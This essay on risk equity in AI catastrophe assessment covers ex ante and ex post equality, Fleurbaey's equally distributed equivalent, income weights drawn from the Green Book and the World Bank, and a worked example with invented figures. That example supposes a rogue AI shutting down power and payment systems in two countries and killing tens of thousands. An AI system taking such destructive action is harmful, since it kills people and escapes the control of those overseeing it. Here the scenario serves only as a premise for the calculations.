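Nobody knows exactly how different people's risks from AI are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this situation, more equal risks always mean more uncertainty about the total number of deaths. If Ann's risk is 100% and Bob's is zero, one person will die. If we know only that each has a 50% risk, the true case could be B, C or D, and the chance that both die could be anywhere from zero to 50%. An assessment that gives the risk to each group therefore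 also needs a separate estimate of the chance that everybody dies.

Surveys do not settle which preference people have. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a 1982 reply to Keeney, most respondents showed catastrophe aversion when comparing one certain death in a group with a small independent risk to each member. But nobody knew who the victim would be, so each person's risk was presumably the same either way, and the answers are little evidence of whether people would accept unequal risks. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed later studies in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

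### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Ex ante equality means that people face equal risks before an event, and ex post equality means that what happens to them is equal. Keeney and Winkler (1985) drew this distinction for risks to life in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*. Cases B, C and D are all equal ex ante, but only case C is sure to be equal ex post.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to judging only final outcomes. Someone who judges this way must be indifferent between cases A and D, since exactly one person dies in each. Yet tossing a coin seems fairer to Ann than choosing her outright. Likewise, if a country has enough vaccine for half its people, a lottery seems fairer than giving it all to the capital, even if the same number die.

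Judging only people's chances can miss a harm that is certain to happen. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives the example of a change in climate that will either help people near the poles and harm people in the tropics, or do the reverse. Both outcomes are much more unequal than the present and clearly worse. But if nobody knows which will happen, each person's expected well-being may be no lower than before, so a purely ex ante measure shows no harm.

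Another difficulty is that once the coin has picked Ann, she can ask for a second toss on the same grounds as the first. Defenders of ex ante equality reply that one fair toss is enough. That seems right, but it means they must consider how a situation came about as well as people's present chances.

Fleurbaey's solution uses the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual outcome. One way to calculate it that reflects an aversion to inequality is to average the square roots of people's well-being and then square the result. Suppose there are two people, and life is worth 1 and death 0. If both live, the equivalent is 1, and if both die, it is 0. If only one lives, it is (½)² = 0.25, which is lower than the plain average of 0.5 because the outcome is unequal.

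The last step is to average over the possible outcomes:

- Case A: 0.25
- Case B: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0 = 0.375
- Case C: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

A higher score is better, so this method ranks C first and A last, the reverse of the extinction-only ranking. Fleurbaey defends this order partly by arguing that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody. Case D also scores 0.25, so the method does not by itself answer Diamond's objection. Fleurbaey assumes that the well-being figures already include any benefit of having had a fair chance, and leaves a fuller treatment of fair lotteries to later work.

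*Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) examines which principles can be combined when comparing whole distributions of possible deaths. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares cost-benefit analysis with five ways of adding up people's well-being. Cost-benefit analysis and three of the five give the same result whether deaths occur together or separately. The choice of method therefore determines part of the answer before anyone collects data.

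### Weights for income losses

A common way to measure how much more a loss harms a poor person than a rich one is logarithmic utility, in which well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The harm from losing $1,000 is then

- at an income of $2,000: ln(2,000) − ln(1,000) ≈ 0.693
- at an income of $50,000: ln(50,000) − ln(49,000) ≈ 0.0202

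A $1,000 loss matters about 34 times as much to a person who earns $2,000 as to one who earns $50,000. For a loss of a few dollars, the figure would be 25, the ratio of the two incomes. It is higher here because $1,000 is half of the poorer person's income.

The World Bank's *Unbreakable* (2016) applies this idea to natural disasters. It estimates asset losses from hazard, exposure and vulnerability, then adds socioeconomic resilience, which is people's ability to cope with those losses and recover. A family with savings may replace a ruined roof, while a family without them may stop buying medicine or take a child out of school. The report expresses the resulting "well-being loss" as the fall in national consumption that would be as bad as the disaster if everyone in the country shared it.

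Rappler's *Natural disasters push 26M into poverty annually* reports that disaster asset losses of $327 billion a year across 117 countries amounted to well-being losses of about $520 billion. Measuring well-being losses can also change which projects look best. In one comparison, building dikes and drains in a poorer area would save fewer assets than building them in a richer one, but would do more for well-being. Because each country's loss is measured against its own average consumption, the global total does not give more weight to a poor country than to a rich one. The total also covers only lost consumption, so deaths have to be counted separately.

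Britain has official rules for weighting. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the guide to appraising public spending, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

In British appraisals that weight losses by income, a pound lost by a group with half the median income counts as about £2.46, and a pound lost by a group with twice the median counts as about 41p. Officials must show the weighted results next to unweighted ones. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published a study of how to use such weights for transport projects. British appraisals normally cover only UK residents, except when they assess foreign aid, so an appraisal could give a poor household in Glasgow more weight than a rich one in Surrey and still leave out a household in Nairobi.

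Adler and colleagues describe a US tradition of adding up gains and losses without weights. From late 2023, federal guidance allowed agencies to use weights, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. When Germany's environment agency estimates the damage from carbon emissions, it goes further than Britain by giving extra weight to losses in poor countries.

Applying the same reasoning to deaths would make a rich person's death count for more than a poor person's. Cost-benefit analysts often value safety by what people would pay for it, and rich people can pay more. Adler and colleagues found that adding up well-being does not avoid this problem, because in their model a richer person has more to lose by dying. Measures that give priority to people who are worse off can avoid it. In practice, governments almost always use one value for everyone. American officials rejected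 a higher value for airline safety, even though richer people would have both paid the cost and received the benefit. For AI, the simplest approach is to weight monetary losses and count every death equally.

### A worked example

Suppose a rogue AI system shuts down power and payment systems for a month in two countries, one rich and one poor, with 100 million people each. People aged 65 and over make up 20% of the population in the rich country and 4% in the poor one. All the figures are invented.

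| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income per person | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| First-month deaths, women under 65 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| First-month deaths, men under 65 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| First-month deaths, women 65 and over | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| First-month deaths, men 65 and over | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| All first-month deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Indirect deaths over the next ten years | 10,000 | 90,000 |
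| Income lost | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance that the system goes on to kill everyone | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |

The poor country and the rich one each lose 20,000 people in the first month, but the poor country has a higher death rate in both age groups. Among people aged 65 and over, the rate is 150 per 100,000 in the poor country and 80 in the rich one. Among younger people, the rates are about 15 and 5. The totals are equal only because the poor country has so few old people, so reporting the totals alone would suggest that the two countries suffered equally.

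Separate figures for women and men also help planners. In the poor country, more women than men under 65 die, perhaps because clinics without electricity cannot handle difficult births. A planner who saw only the total number of deaths might send generators to the wrong wards.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The security programme protects data centres and hospital networks in the rich country. It also halves the chance of extinction, because the most powerful AI systems run in those data centres. The clinic programme gives solar panels and batteries to clinics in the poor country, and cash to families who lose their income. The table shows what each programme would achieve if the incident happened.

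| Measure | Security programme | Clinic programme | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-month deaths prevented | 8,000 | 5,000 | Security |
| All deaths prevented over ten years, without extinction | 10,000 | 45,000 | Clinics |
| Income saved | $40 billion | $8 billion | Security |
| Income saved, weighted | $41 billion | $217 billion | Clinics |
| Reduction in the chance of extinction | 1 in a million | None | Security |
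| Expected deaths prevented, including extinction | 18,000 | 45,000 | Clinics |
| Death rate in the poor country relative to the rich one | 5.5 | 2.2 | Clinics |

The weighted figures use logarithmic utility and express losses in dollars as valued by someone earning $50,000. They assume that everyone in a country loses the same amount, which probably understates the harm. If the poor country's $20 billion loss fell on a fifth of its people, at $1,000 each, the weighted loss would be about 30% larger.

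The security programme reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, which prevents 8,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. It would prevent more expected deaths than the clinic programme if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 4.4 in a million. Anyone who also counted Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future lives would choose the security programme no matter how many people the clinics saved.

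The first-month count would mislead a government that wanted to save as many people now alive as possible, because most of the people the clinic programme saves would otherwise die after the first month, as most hurricane victims do in Young and Hsiang's estimates. The last row should never be the only basis for the choice, because a programme could also narrow the gap between the two countries by letting more people die in the rich one.

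### Objections

#### The weights are contested

Economists disagree about how quickly the value of money falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates between 1.0 and 1.5 for the exponent that describes this fall. The Treasury uses 1.0 to compare people living at different times and 1.3 to compare people living now.

Leaving out weights amounts to choosing an exponent of zero, which counts a dollar the same for everybody, so it does not avoid the dispute. Assessors often do not need to know the exact exponent. The Green Book recommends calculating a "switching value", the point at which a changed assumption would reverse the decision. In the worked example, the clinic programme saves more weighted income with any exponent above about 0.5, so economists who favour 1.0 and those who favour 1.5 would agree on the ranking.

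Some economists prefer to choose the project with the largest total gain and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. This is reasonable within a country that does redistribute, but it works poorly for the two countries in the example, because no government taxes the first to compensate the second.

#### The data are thin

No one could fill in the first table for a real AI failure with much confidence, especially the deaths over ten years. Precise figures could make guesses look more reliable than they are.

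Assessors can give ranges and leave a cell blank where they know nothing. Leaving out later deaths altogether amounts to estimating them at zero, which is probably less accurate than a rough guess. A rough guess can also be accurate enough to choose between programmes. In the example, the clinic programme prevents 40,000 of the later deaths, and that figure could be almost eight times too high before the security programme would save more people over ten years. If the numbers of people saved differed by only a few per cent, the data would not justify choosing between the programmes on this measure.

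A long table also lets officials pick whichever row supports the programme they already wanted. This would be harder if they had to name their main measure before seeing the results.

#### A catastrophe that kills everyone is perfectly equal

If an AI system killed everyone, every group would have the same death rate. Measuring only inequality would therefore give the absurd result that extinction is better than a blackout that mostly killed the poor.

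Fleurbaey's method scores one death at 0.25 and two deaths at 0, so killing Bob as well as Ann always makes the outcome worse, even though it makes them equal. A measure of inequality alone would count the second death as an improvement. That is a good objection to using inequality as the only measure, but hardly anyone proposes doing so.

The harder problem is that Fleurbaey's method ranks case C above case A, which means it ranks a 50% chance that everyone dies above the certain death of one person out of two. He thinks this seems wrong mainly because people worry that a catastrophe would also prevent later generations from existing. He sets that worry aside by assuming a fixed population that includes everyone who will ever live. This assumption is reasonable for a blackout or an ordinary epidemic, but it fails for extinction, which changes how many people will ever live.

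*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), which discusses whether a physics experiment could destroy the world, argues that a small chance of a global catastrophe is at least as unacceptable as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. On this view, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is at least as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. Fleurbaey's method, by contrast, would treat that chance as less bad than the deaths if future people were left out. An assessment that reported only the 8,000 expected deaths would hide this disagreement, so the chance of extinction needs its own row.
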